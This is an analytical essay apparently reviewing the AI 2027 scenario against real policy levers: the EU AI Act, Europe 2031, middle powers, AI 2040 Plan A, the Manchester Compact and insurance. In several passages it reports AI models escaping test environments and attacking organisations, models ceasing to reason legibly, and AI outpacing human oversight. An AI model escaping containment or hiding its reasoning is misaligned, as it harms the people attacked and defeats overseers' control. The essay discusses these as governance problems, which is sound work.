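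Still, there is a good case that local vetoes of data centers are the omission from AI 2027 most likely to delay the growth of compute. A town council can block a data center without knowing that Agent-4 exists or caring about AI risk, and its residents will have more reasons to object with every new campus. It can also act years before a takeoff. Labs and the White House have more trouble buying off dozens of towns than five chief executives, and Congress has traditionally left land use to the states.

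This case is weakest on timing, because most campuses that lose a vote in late 2026 would not have opened until 2028 or later, and superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in AI 2027's race ending. The refusals therefore matter more on the AI Futures Project's later dates, and they would matter far more if states also paused construction. In the spring, at least 11 states were considering a pause, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*. In a Bowling Green State University poll in October, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban. Ohio ranks fifth in the country for data-centre projects, and a statewide pause there would probably stop more planned capacity than all 41 of November's local votes.

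## The European Union

The EU passed its law on frontier models, the AI Act, before any American state passed one. The Act entered into force in August 2024, eight months before AI 2027 came out. It made an AI Office inside the European Commission, the EU's executive, responsible for supervising the companies that develop the largest models. In AI 2027, this office isn't kept informed because OpenBrain hasn't deployed its best models in Europe.

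That explanation assumes that a lab can legally withhold information about a model from the EU by keeping the model in-house. If that is wrong, the AI Office could question OpenBrain about Agent-2 from January 2027 and would be one of the best-informed outsiders in the story.

### What the Act requires

The rules on general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks) began to apply in August 2025. Developers must document how they built a model, give other companies the information they need to build on it, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. They must also test models with "systemic risk" for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train.

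The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how AI companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model by the time they put it on the EU market. They also promise to report incidents quickly, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

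Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Models that stay in the lab

OpenBrain's lawyers would have a good case that none of this covers Agent-2, which never goes on sale. The duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before that point. Another clause exempts research, testing and development in general until a model goes on sale.

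The Commission could reply that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that gets onto the internet and breaks into a company is in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as something a developer does to gather data, and an escape is an accident.

The Commission would have a better argument under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that guide judges without binding them. According to this recital, the duties don't apply to a company's internal use of its own model if that use isn't essential to a product for other people and doesn't affect anyone's rights. OpenBrain uses Agent-2 to build Agent-3 and releases Agent-3-mini in July 2027, so the Commission could argue that its internal use of Agent-2 was essential to that product.

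The Commission could also rely on its own guidelines, which count everything that a developer builds on one large pre-training run (the first and usually most expensive stage of training) as a single model. If OpenBrain made Agent-3 and Agent-3-mini from the same run and sold the smaller one in Europe, the Commission could demand a risk assessment that covered both. But it could not make that argument until July, when the public also learns about the model.

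California's SB 53 covers more of what happens inside AI labs, so the state's emergency office could learn about Agent-2 three months before the EU had any clear right to ask about it.

### The first investigations

The Commission has started to test how far its powers extend in real cases. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including whether the breaches had affected anyone based in the EU.

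*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers had already disputed the Act's reach in October. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the open question is whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment at all.

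If the Commission wins, AI 2027's explanation for the EU's ignorance would be much weaker, because labs would have to give the Commission some account of the risks of unreleased models. The Commission would still have to work faster. Formal proceedings looked close about five months after OpenAI's disclosure. At that pace, proceedings over the October 2027 leak would open in March 2028, three months after superintelligence in the race ending and one month before it in the slowdown ending. Some of the delay in 2026 was unavoidable because the Commission had no enforcement powers until August, so a second case would probably go faster.

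### What the EU could take away

The largest fine the Commission could impose on OpenBrain in 2027 is 3% of its 2026 revenue of $35 billion, or about $1.05 billion. OpenBrain spends that much on compute in under ten days.

Losing European customers could cost OpenBrain more. *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen et al., 2026) assumes that Europe accounts for nearly a quarter of American labs' frontier inference in 2029. If Europe also supplied a quarter of OpenBrain's revenue, a ban would cost the company about $8.75 billion a year, equal to about 80 days of its compute spending.

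An EU ban would cost a lab its European revenue only if the lab had no other use for its chips. With compute as scarce as it was in late 2026, it could sell the same capacity to Americans or use it for research. In Europe 2031, Washington itself cuts Europe's share, and the labs' profits don't noticeably change. The EU therefore gets the least power from its market when chips are scarce, which is when it gets the most from ASML's lithography machines. From January 2027, OpenBrain also doesn't want to sell its best models to anyone, so a Commission ban on them would not cost it any sales.

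### Who wrote Europe 2031, and how

*Europe 2031* appeared in June 2026. The English page listed seven authors, including a venture capitalist, an MIT professor who also works at Google DeepMind, and Daan Juijn of the Brussels think tank Arq Foundation. The Dutch edition added an eighth, Maximilian Negele, who had led research on European frontier AI at RAND. The journalist Tom Chivers turned their draft into a story.

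Europe 2031's *About* (2026) names AI 2027 as a major inspiration and thanks its lead authors. It also credits Leicht, who criticized AI 2027 on funding, with heavily shaping the storyline. The Europe 2031 group worked mostly in its free time and took no money from the AI industry.

Unlike the AI 2027 team, they say that their story is "not meant to be a prediction". Everything up to June 2026 happened, except for the private lives of the two main characters. The rest is speculation that the group tried to keep consistent with existing trends. Negele told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, that the group had tried policy papers and explanations to officials, but none had had a lasting effect.

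### The plot

Caroline Dubois works on trade at the European Commission, and her friend Christian Vogt runs an AI company in San Francisco. In 2025 Caroline's colleagues take the cheap Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as proof that Europe can catch up without much compute. The Commission announces a €200 billion AI fund that is mostly repackaged money. By June 2026 Europe hosts 5% of the world's AI compute and the United States hosts 80%. The largest European AI supercomputer runs at 83 megawatts, compared with 1,250 for the largest American one.

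The fictional part begins in August 2026, when the German chancellor returns from San Francisco convinced that AI will change everything. Technical advisers want emergency powers to build data centres, but they lose the argument to political advisers, who fear that voters would throw out any government that tried. At a summit in Strasbourg in September, France and Germany back a rule that critical public services must run entirely on European cloud and AI software by 2032. The Commission also charges an American developer under the AI Act. In reality, the Commission was still only preparing investigations by December.

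In June 2027 the Chinese lab Zimo releases the weights of a model that is very good at hacking. Criminals use it to lock the computer systems of hospitals and regional governments, and the agencies that switched early to European software are the ones paying ransoms. Washington and Beijing then both restrict open models, which leaves Europe more dependent on American models.

In 2028 Washington forces the Dutch to stop ASML's remaining exports of older machines to China. The Dutch get little help from other EU members and nothing in return. That August, AI models stop reasoning in language that people can read. Experts in Brussels want the AI Office to make developers prove that they understand their models, but it is already in disputes with two American companies and the Commission is afraid to start another. This is the only point in the story when the AI Act might have changed how labs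 build AI.

In April 2029 the US starts to ration frontier AI by country. A provider can sell at most 25% of its frontier inference to a group of about 100 countries that includes most of Europe. Europe was using nearly that much on its own, so its allocation roughly halves. The Commission proposes to retaliate under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, an EU trade law, but the vote fails. The harshest option would have been to restrict ASML's sales and servicing to chip factories in Arizona.

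In one scenario, the leading American lab, Atlas, is buying distressed European carmakers by 2030 and turning their plants into robot factories. When Berlin blocks the purchase of Germany's largest carmaker, the White House announces huge car tariffs within 72 hours, and three weeks later the sale goes through as a "partnership". Tax revenue falls, welfare costs rise, and investors lose confidence in French and Italian debt. Chinese state funds lend to southern Europe, and by early 2031 the euro is close to breaking up.

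### The ultimatum over ASML

In March 2031 the American vice president calls the leaders of the Netherlands, Germany and France. Washington wants to put ASML into a joint Dutch-American holding company and control the votes on its output, customers and technology transfers. In return it offers investment and yearly payments to every European, starting at perhaps €100 each. The three leaders decline, so Washington publishes the offer and threatens to cut the whole EU off from American AI. Beijing responds with threats over rare earths and robots.

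In the scenario by Juijn and colleagues, six European leaders fly to Washington and disagree among themselves, while an American AI that has read all their messages advises the other side. The main story ends before anyone decides. Schaefer (2026), in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, summarises the scene as the EU caving in. That is a natural guess, since Caroline says in the 2034 epilogue that Europe "screwed up royally with ASML".

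By then, a European threat to withhold the machines would have been weak, because the US had stockpiled enough machines and maintenance knowledge to hold out longer than Europe could without frontier AI. The threat would have worked better in 2028 or earlier, when chip factories urgently needed machines and the US had no such reserve.

### The remedies and the bargaining chip

In the epilogue, Caroline explains what she would have done. She wanted tens of gigawatts of data centres in Europe, in special zones that cut permit times from two years to three months, and she accepted that American companies would have to build many of them. The summary of Europe 2031 adds a small coalition of countries with a strong position in the AI supply chain, easier hiring and firing combined with generous support for displaced workers, a push into robotics, and a hopeful account of what AI could do for people.

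The critics have concentrated on the data centres. Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, calculated that to reach the target of 15% of world compute by 2031, Europe would need about 55 gigawatts of capacity, up from about 2 today. Running that capacity all year would take more electricity than Germany used in 2024. Capacity would have to almost double every year for five years.

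Co-authors Negele and Juijn defend the plan by arguing that compute on European soil gives Europe leverage. If Washington cut Europe off from American models, Europe could cut the power to American data centres. Kaltheuner says the authors assume that the world's data centre power will grow tenfold in five years. If it does, and chips keep getting 1.35 times as efficient each year, compute will grow about 2.1-fold a year, and a lab that lost 15% of its compute would need about two and a half months to regain it. That delay would matter in a close race with China, but Europe would lose much more in the same dispute. The threat is still fairly believable, because the data centres would be of little use to Europe once Washington had cut off access.

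Kaltheuner doubts that any guarantee would hold. In the story, Washington rations AI as a routine decision in a shortage, and a promise that lasts only while it requires no sacrifice from Washington is worth very little. Two days after Europe 2031 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its newest Fable model. Europe 2031 had not forecast anything like that before 2029. The order supports both the scenario's warning and Kaltheuner's point about guarantees.

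Other critics think the proposed remedy would backfire. Max von Thun argues in *What Europe 2031 gets wrong* that favourable treatment for Big Tech's data centres makes the dependent future far more likely. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe told Schaefer that such partnerships would give Europe a false sense of security. He would rather Europe built on its strengths in lithography, chip packaging and specialised models. Juijn replied that few European firms can build data centres at that scale.

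### Is the story a bet?

Kaltheuner's broader objection is that Europe 2031 presents a bet as a forecast. Its recommendations succeed only if AI spreads through society within years, the best models keep a lasting lead, that lead makes money for their owners, it also makes money for the countries that rent the models, and Europe can become a major player in robotics. If each condition had, say, a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be only 17%. They probably aren't independent, since very fast progress would make both rapid spread and a lasting lead more likely, so the combined chance would be higher.

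Even a 17% chance of ruin can justify an expensive precaution if it works. Kaltheuner accepts that ignoring a real danger would be a mistake, but objects that the forecast dramatises only that mistake. It leaves out the billions wasted, labour protections lost and deeper dependence on three American cloud companies if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

The weakest assumption in *Europe 2031* is probably that frontier models will keep a lasting lead. Citing Epoch AI, Kaltheuner puts the average gap between the frontier and the models behind it at three to four months, down from as much as one to two years in 2023–24. *Europe 2031* also needs both superpowers to restrict open models, because otherwise Europe could download models nearly as good as the frontier ones. Kaltheuner asks why Beijing would give up its best means of spreading Chinese AI. By July, Negele could reply that China had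 begun to restrict access to some open models.

A sharp fall in AI investment would also spoil the bet. Science Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* notes that the scenario dismisses doubts about AI's profitability.

In *A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sarah Weiler shares the worry that the story hides its assumptions. She adds that a huge build-out might speed up AI development and use up the political energy that Europe could spend on slowing the race. A commenter defended the scenario by comparing it to a fire alarm, which nobody expects to be as thorough as a fire-safety report. Weiler mostly agreed, but thought many readers would take in only the story and miss the caveats on the other pages.

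The paper partly answered Weiler in advance. Its authors write that they think there is a serious chance of AI going badly wrong, up to human extinction, and that they deliberately left most of this out because a Europe without power can't reduce any of the risks. This is a fair reply about their motives, but it doesn't settle whether building more compute makes those risks worse.

### One race and a few capitals

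In the discussion under Weiler's post, another commenter argued that telling the story as a race decides its outcome in advance. A race ranks everyone on a single line, so a large market, skilled workers and decent relations with both superpowers matter only if they raise Europe's rank. Even ASML, which both superpowers need, ends up as something for Washington to seize. This is a good argument about the first years of the story, when the EU still has things to trade. By 2031, though, there is a reason for ASML's weakness, because Washington has the machines it needs.

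Orlowski's *Running the Wrong Race*, a commentary from the National University of Singapore, makes a similar point about the many kinds of AI. Orlowski also notes that nearly everything important in Europe 2031 happens between Paris, Berlin and Brussels, though the EU has 27 members. Orlowski would let countries lead where they are strong, such as Estonia in digital government and the Nordic countries in energy, and points to the European Space Agency, whose members choose which optional programmes to pay for.

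The failed 2029 vote supports Orlowski's point. EU decisions of this kind normally need the support of 15 of the 27 states, with 65% of the population. In the story, the Netherlands, Ireland, Poland and the three Baltic states vote against, and Italy abstains. Together they have about 28% of the EU's people, so the other 20 states could have passed the measure without them. The most important European decision in the scenario therefore depends on at least one more country, perhaps one the size of Spain, withholding its support, and Juijn and colleagues don't say which or why.

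### Whether Europe at the centre changes anything

In Europe 2031, very few European decisions alter the course of AI, and those that do mostly help the Americans. China loses access to ASML's older machines because the Dutch give way. A European research institute produces the robotics models that eventually work, but Atlas then hires away four of its best researchers and uses the carmakers' factories to build. ASML's limited output holds back compute from 2028, but nobody in Europe chooses this as a policy.

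The ending differs from both of AI 2027's. In 2034 people are still alive, Caroline lives in New Mexico on Christian's money, and the US and China have narrowly avoided a war over Taiwan. The EU's actions did not cause this outcome. Putting the EU at the centre shows whom the race harms, including Caroline's brother, who can't find a job.

Caroline says that with enough leverage, Europe might have forced the US and China to slow down, or at least to talk to each other. An earlier plan for the story seems to have come closer to showing this. According to the *About* page of an earlier draft, the story split in April 2027 into two branches called "The Drift" and "The Fight", but the published version has only one path. In CFG's Plateau scenario, Europe does seize its chance, but only because AI runs into technical limits.

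Europe 2031 has later dates than AI 2027 for reasons unrelated to Europe. In November 2028, the leading labs in Europe 2031 make algorithmic progress a little more than twice as fast as humans alone would, and a shortage of compute stops them from going faster. In AI 2027, OpenBrain reaches that speed in late 2026. Real labs may already have reached it too, and by the higher estimates of Anthropic's speedup in October 2026, Europe 2031 is about two years too slow. Caroline's plan takes five years to bring Europe to 15% of the world's compute, so a Europe that started building in 2026 would have only a small part of that compute when it needed it for bargaining.

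## US allies and middle powers

Some countries outside the EU already have the kind of bargaining power that Europe would need five years to build under Caroline's plan. South Korean companies make most of the memory in AI chips, Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced logic dies, and Britain has a government institute that has tested frontier models for three years. AI 2027 still treats these countries as bystanders, who learn from the October 2027 leak that they have been looking at obsolete models.

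Countries like these are *middle powers*, states other than the US and China with enough wealth, technology or diplomatic weight to affect AI policy. The table shows actions some of them could take.

| Country | What it could learn | What it could refuse | How soon a lab would feel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | How frontier models do in its own tests | Permission for Google DeepMind's research in London | Weeks, but only if the lab is Google's |
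| Taiwan | What TSMC's customers order | Nearly all advanced logic dies | Months |
| South Korea | What its AI Safety Institute finds | Most high-bandwidth memory | Months |
| Japan | What its AI safety institute finds | Photoresist and other chipmaking materials | Months, once factories use up their stocks |
| Canada | What its AI safety institute finds | Sites for new data centres | Years |
| Malaysia, Singapore, the Gulf states | Who rents the data centres on their soil | Electricity for those data centres | At once |

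A lab that loses a site in one country can build in another. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and American projects move faster than those in most other countries. If a lab had a quarter of its compute abroad and every host country switched it off on the same day, the lab would make up the loss in about two and a half months, assuming its compute grew fourfold a year. One host acting alone would delay the lab much less.

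Supplying chip parts differs from hosting data centres because a chip needs all of its parts. If Taiwan, South Korea and Japan each had an independent 20% chance of refusing to supply, the chance of at least one refusal would be 49%, and a single refusal would hold up most production. If the three were hosting data centres instead, a lab could move to any country still willing to host it, and the chance that all three refused would be under 1%.

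The 20% is invented and probably too high. All three countries count on American help against their neighbours, and their chip companies would lose their best customers. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tried something similar by tightening exports of three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. The factories found other sources and kept running, and Japan dropped the restrictions in 2023.

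Allies could also trade intelligence for access to OpenBrain's best model. In AI 2027, Washington wants its Five Eyes partners' goodwill, which gives them something to bargain with. They could offer reports on Chinese AI projects or on chips passing through their ports. But a President who thinks he is winning has little reason to give much in return.

### The June 2026 cut-off

In June 2026, US allies learned how quickly Washington could cut off an AI model they were already using. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could access its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule applied "whether inside or outside the United States", according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and it covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic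 couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that a US company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards that would have let users find and exploit unknown security flaws. On 26 June the department exempted some "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos. Anthropic said the organisations that regained access to Mythos were American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable, so the restriction on that model lasted at least two weeks. The general shutdown had ended by October, when Epoch AI published its test of Fable 5.

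The order's legal basis was weak. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the cloud, without receiving the underlying technology, didn't count as an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

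Politicians outside the US accused Washington of turning access to AI into a weapon, according to news published by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe describes "a major panic" among AI thinkers outside the US, who urged their governments to act. Britain was changing prime ministers, and Manthorpe reported that Andy Burnham, the likely successor, and his team didn't see AI as a priority in itself. On 30 November, five and a half months after the cut-off, Burnham called for an international agreement. If a prime minister took as long to respond to OpenBrain's July 2027 announcement, the call would come in December, the month superintelligence arrives.

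In AI 2027, US allies don't know what they are missing because OpenBrain has never sold its best models. Anthropic's foreign customers, by contrast, knew about the cut-off within a day because the models they were paying for stopped working. A government can hardly hide a restriction on a product that is already on sale, so that kind of secrecy has to start before release.

The cut-off resembled the scenario more closely in who regained access first, as American organisations got Mythos back while foreign ones waited. How far a country falls behind while it waits depends on how fast AI is improving. At the pace METR estimates for Anthropic in October 2026, about 1.9 times the earlier rate, two weeks without the newest model would put a country a little under four weeks of ordinary progress behind. At the pace AI 2027 gives for October 2027, the same two weeks would put it almost a year of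 ordinary progress behind.

### What Britain learns by testing

Among the allies, Britain probably has the most insight into frontier AI, because of its AI Security Institute. The campaign group PauseAI cites the institute's finding that Claude Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) recognises that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenBrain's promise to share models with Britain doesn't cover that stage.

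On 29 November the AI Security Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about AI systems that help to build their successors. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their view that there is no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques can keep more capable systems safe. It also reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. The institute's *Technical primer*, published the day after the letter, explains that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

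Britain therefore knows a lot, but it depends on the labs for much of what it knows about their internal work. The institute isn't asking for the power to impose requirements on developers. A good argument for this is that companies are more willing to let in a partner than a regulator. But a lab in OpenBrain's position could stop cooperating without breaking any British law.

South Korea's safety institute may benefit less from its partnership with Washington. *US signs collaboration agreements with Japan and South Korea* quotes the White House on a deal that refocuses joint US and South Korean work on measurement and standards. Better measurement would make test results easier to compare, but it wouldn't entitle South Korea to see an unreleased model.

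Burnham has offered other countries the British institute's expertise, so one well-informed ally could in principle inform many. But a lab would presumably stop sharing its secrets if it found them circulating among 20 governments.

Britain partly passes the first of the three tests, and it could act within weeks. It does worst on the third, because most labs need very little from Britain. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, is the exception. If Google were leading the race, British law would apply to many of the leading lab's researchers. AI 2027 does not address this possibility because its leading lab is American.

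### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI 2027 team gave other countries slightly more to do in its next scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, which came out in July 2026. The AI Futures Project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but a deal between the American and Chinese governments delays it until 2040. The American government makes only good choices, while other countries behave as the team thinks they really would. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that writing out a policy as a story is a form of "scenario scrutiny", because many plans turn out not to work when someone works through them in detail.

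Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a deal in which Washington and Beijing take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They tell the few companies that design and make the chips to sell only to licensed customers, and they send inspectors to check. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres the size of small cities. The team estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of the chips. The countries then move the chips to licensed data centres, where each can monitor the other using equipment that would take a year or two to develop.

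Training stops while the governments negotiate. When it resumes, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still build the models, but they have to publish their algorithms and training methods. They don't publish the models' weights, which would let anyone run them. Both countries raise a shared limit on capabilities and pause in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as good as the best human experts. These AIs then work on alignment for years, and around 2040, once everyone is very confident that it has worked, governments give AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons.

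If the deal broke down before then, the world would have far more chips than at the start, so a new race would go much faster than the one the deal had stopped. The proposed solution is to put new data centres where the rival can easily reach them. China builds in Canada and the US builds in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces move to take the Chinese data centres, and China destroys its own chips to keep the US from getting them. The reverse happens in Mongolia. Neither superpower has to attack the other's territory, and the host countries get payments, jobs and a share of the new AI economy.

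The agreement starts with the US and China and eventually includes every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, calls the other members "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" on Astral Codex Ten. They follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Alexander thinks including them isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. He describes the chipmaking countries other than the US and China as "client states kept on very short leashes".

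The plan depends on these countries' cooperation. The team calculates that a secret Chinese project with the missing 1.5% of compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. If a third country hosted twice that amount for China and turned inspectors away, the hidden share would triple to 4.5%. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute. Sales records might not help much with these chips, because inspectors would need customs records from the countries they passed through.

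### What Plan A's critics say about its cast

Congress and the AI companies have much smaller parts in Plan A than the two presidents. The team expects the leading companies to oppose the deal strongly because it takes away their lead, but assumes the US president will go ahead anyway. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the executive does not run the US alone. Private companies own the labs and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts decide property claims, states influence construction, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

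A President could avoid a Senate vote, as Barack Obama did with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. But Donald Trump pulled out of that deal in 2018, and Plan A's deal has to survive at least two presidential elections before 2040. A frightened Congress might well vote for the deal, so Friedman's objection is strongest as a doubt about how long it would last.

Friedman notes that Plan A puts its own chance of happening at only 3–15%, and the chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. If the second figure assumes that the deal has begun, the chance that it both begins and stays healthy for ten years is between about 2% and 8%. These are poor odds, but they aren't much of an argument against recommending the plan, because Kokotajlo expects every alternative to go worse. Alexander presents the plan as a minimum standard that other proposals should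 have to beat.

The criticism about third countries seems harder to answer. Friedman argues that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the countries that host data centres would all bargain for things such as security guarantees, exemptions or access to technology. Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations. Yet it needs a host that the US can reach quickly and China can't defend, which leaves few choices besides Canada and Mexico. Canada would have to accept Chinese property that the US has promised to seize in a crisis. It could reasonably refuse or demand a great deal in return, which gives it real power over the deal, but Plan A doesn't show it making a decision.

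Friedman also thinks that data centres built to be easy to destroy could make a crisis more dangerous, because a government that feared losing them might act first in a false alarm. The team could answer that seizing a data centre in Mongolia is much less likely to start a nuclear war than bombing one in Virginia. Both points can be true, since the arrangement could make a clash more likely but less deadly.

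Another critique, the LessWrong post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AIs to keep learning on the job, American regulators want to ban it, and the President and Xi Jinping shout at and threaten each other until they agree. In general, the plan bans practices that most nations consider unsafe, with each nation's view "weighted by bargaining clout".

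How much say allies would have depends on how influence is measured. If it is measured by compute, the US would never need an ally's support, because American companies have about 70% of the world's total in AI 2027. By economic output, the US has only about a quarter, so it would need several allies for a majority. The critic doubts that other democracies would get any real say, because China would object to a system in which they could outvote it. Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to include. Kokotajlo added that even a loose arrangement would be much better than today's situation, and offered to adopt a better structure if anyone proposed one.

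### Middle powers acting together

Middle powers could also organise without waiting for the US to invite them. Brookings, an American think tank, argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others together have enough money, talent and technology to avoid having to choose between depending on the US and depending on China. It wants their governments to make binding commitments to buy from one another's companies, which would give those companies reliable first customers, revenue that banks would lend against, and data from real use. Because China is already so strong, Brookings recommends concentrating on uses where security, reliability and legal control matter more than cost.

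This would do much more to protect members from another June 2026 than to slow a takeoff. A Korean hospital using a Korean model could keep working if Washington cut off access to Fable, but OpenBrain's research would continue as before.

The website asi-prevention.com makes a bolder proposal, that middle powers band together to prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. The obvious objection is that they could not enforce it. Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, describes middle powers as struggling to close a growing gap in AI capacity while the US and China put national advantage first.

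The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could together stop production of most of the world's advanced AI chips. A coalition could also keep the first country to defy the United States from bearing all the retaliation. For example, if American retaliation cost one member 4% of its GDP, ten members with equally large economies could share the cost at 0.4% each. But a coalition couldn't easily replace American military protection, which probably matters more to Taiwan than money.

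It would also have to act early, before it had much evidence. Stopping chip production in October 2027, when the leak gives the allies proof, would make almost no difference by December. Chatham House recommends that governments prepare now for an AI crisis so that they can coordinate afterwards, which makes sense if the crisis leaves time to recover. In AI 2027 the allies have two months, so any sanctions would need to start automatically and affect data centres as well as chips.

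Washington set up Pax Silica, the main existing alliance covering the chip supply chain, in December 2025 to make its partners less dependent on China for chips and rare earths. According to Tom's Hardware, its founding members were Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, and it later added others, including India, Norway and the Netherlands. The first members' signatures were non-binding, and Canada and Taiwan have taken part without signing. A coalition to restrain American labs would have to recruit several of these governments, which have promised to help America compete.

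### The Manchester Compact

Britain's own proposal relies on persuasion. On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
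- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of possible standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham discussed the pace of AI progress with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before the speech. A recent cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry gave Burnham a more immediate reason for concern. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the attack showed evidence of help from AI.

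The second guardrail could change AI 2027 the most. If it covered models that labs keep in-house, the allies could learn about Agent-2 in early 2027 instead of relying on a leak in October. But the four points don't mention internal models, and nothing yet obliges a company or country to follow them.

The Compact needs the support of both the US and China (Krasodomski 2026, *How the UK should push for safer AI*). Both belong to the G20, which normally decides by consensus, so either can block strong wording. Britain has already brought them together for the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the dangers of frontier AI but imposed no duties. The US boycotted the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg, and the other members adopted a declaration without it. A declaration adopted without the US could influence British or Japanese policy, but it wouldn't bind an American lab.

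A Compact signed at the British summit would come too late to affect the October vote on Agent-4, since G20 leaders usually meet in November or December. It would have a better chance if takeoff came between mid-2028 and mid-2030, the later window in the AI Futures Project's projections.

Britain could regulate frontier labs sooner by acting alone. A law requiring every lab with researchers in Britain to let the AI Security Institute test its internal models would immediately cover Google DeepMind, so the institute would no longer depend on that lab's goodwill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement first, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight. This is reasonable if the government fears that Google would move the work to California or that other labs would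 stop cooperating with the institute, but British rules for frontier labs may then have to wait until the United States and China agree.

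## Insurers and the liability they price

An insurer can put pressure on an AI company without a treaty or a new law. It can charge more for a policy, ask for safety checks before selling one, or refuse to sell at all. AI 2027 has no insurers, so OpenBrain never faces this pressure.

The pressure comes from *liability*, the legal duty to pay for harm to other people. Someone harmed by an AI product sues. The company loses or settles, and its insurer pays part of the bill. The insurer then raises premiums, adds conditions or stops offering the cover, and the company or its customers change how they use AI. The table shows these steps for a small harm and for a catastrophe.

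| Link | A chatbot misleads a customer | An AI escapes from a lab and causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to lawsuit | The customer knows what happened and sues | Victims may never learn the cause, and if everyone dies nobody sues |
| Lawsuit to damages | The company can easily pay | The damages may exceed everything the lab owns |
| Damages to premium | Past claims give the insurer something to price from | The insurer has no past claims and excludes the risk |
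| Premium to behaviour | The company fixes the chatbot or drops it | The lab carries on without cover |

### Lawsuits so far

The cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI was almost eleven times as high in 2025 as in 2021, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Chatbot companies had hoped to be protected by Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Courts have refused to apply it to chatbots, according to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*.

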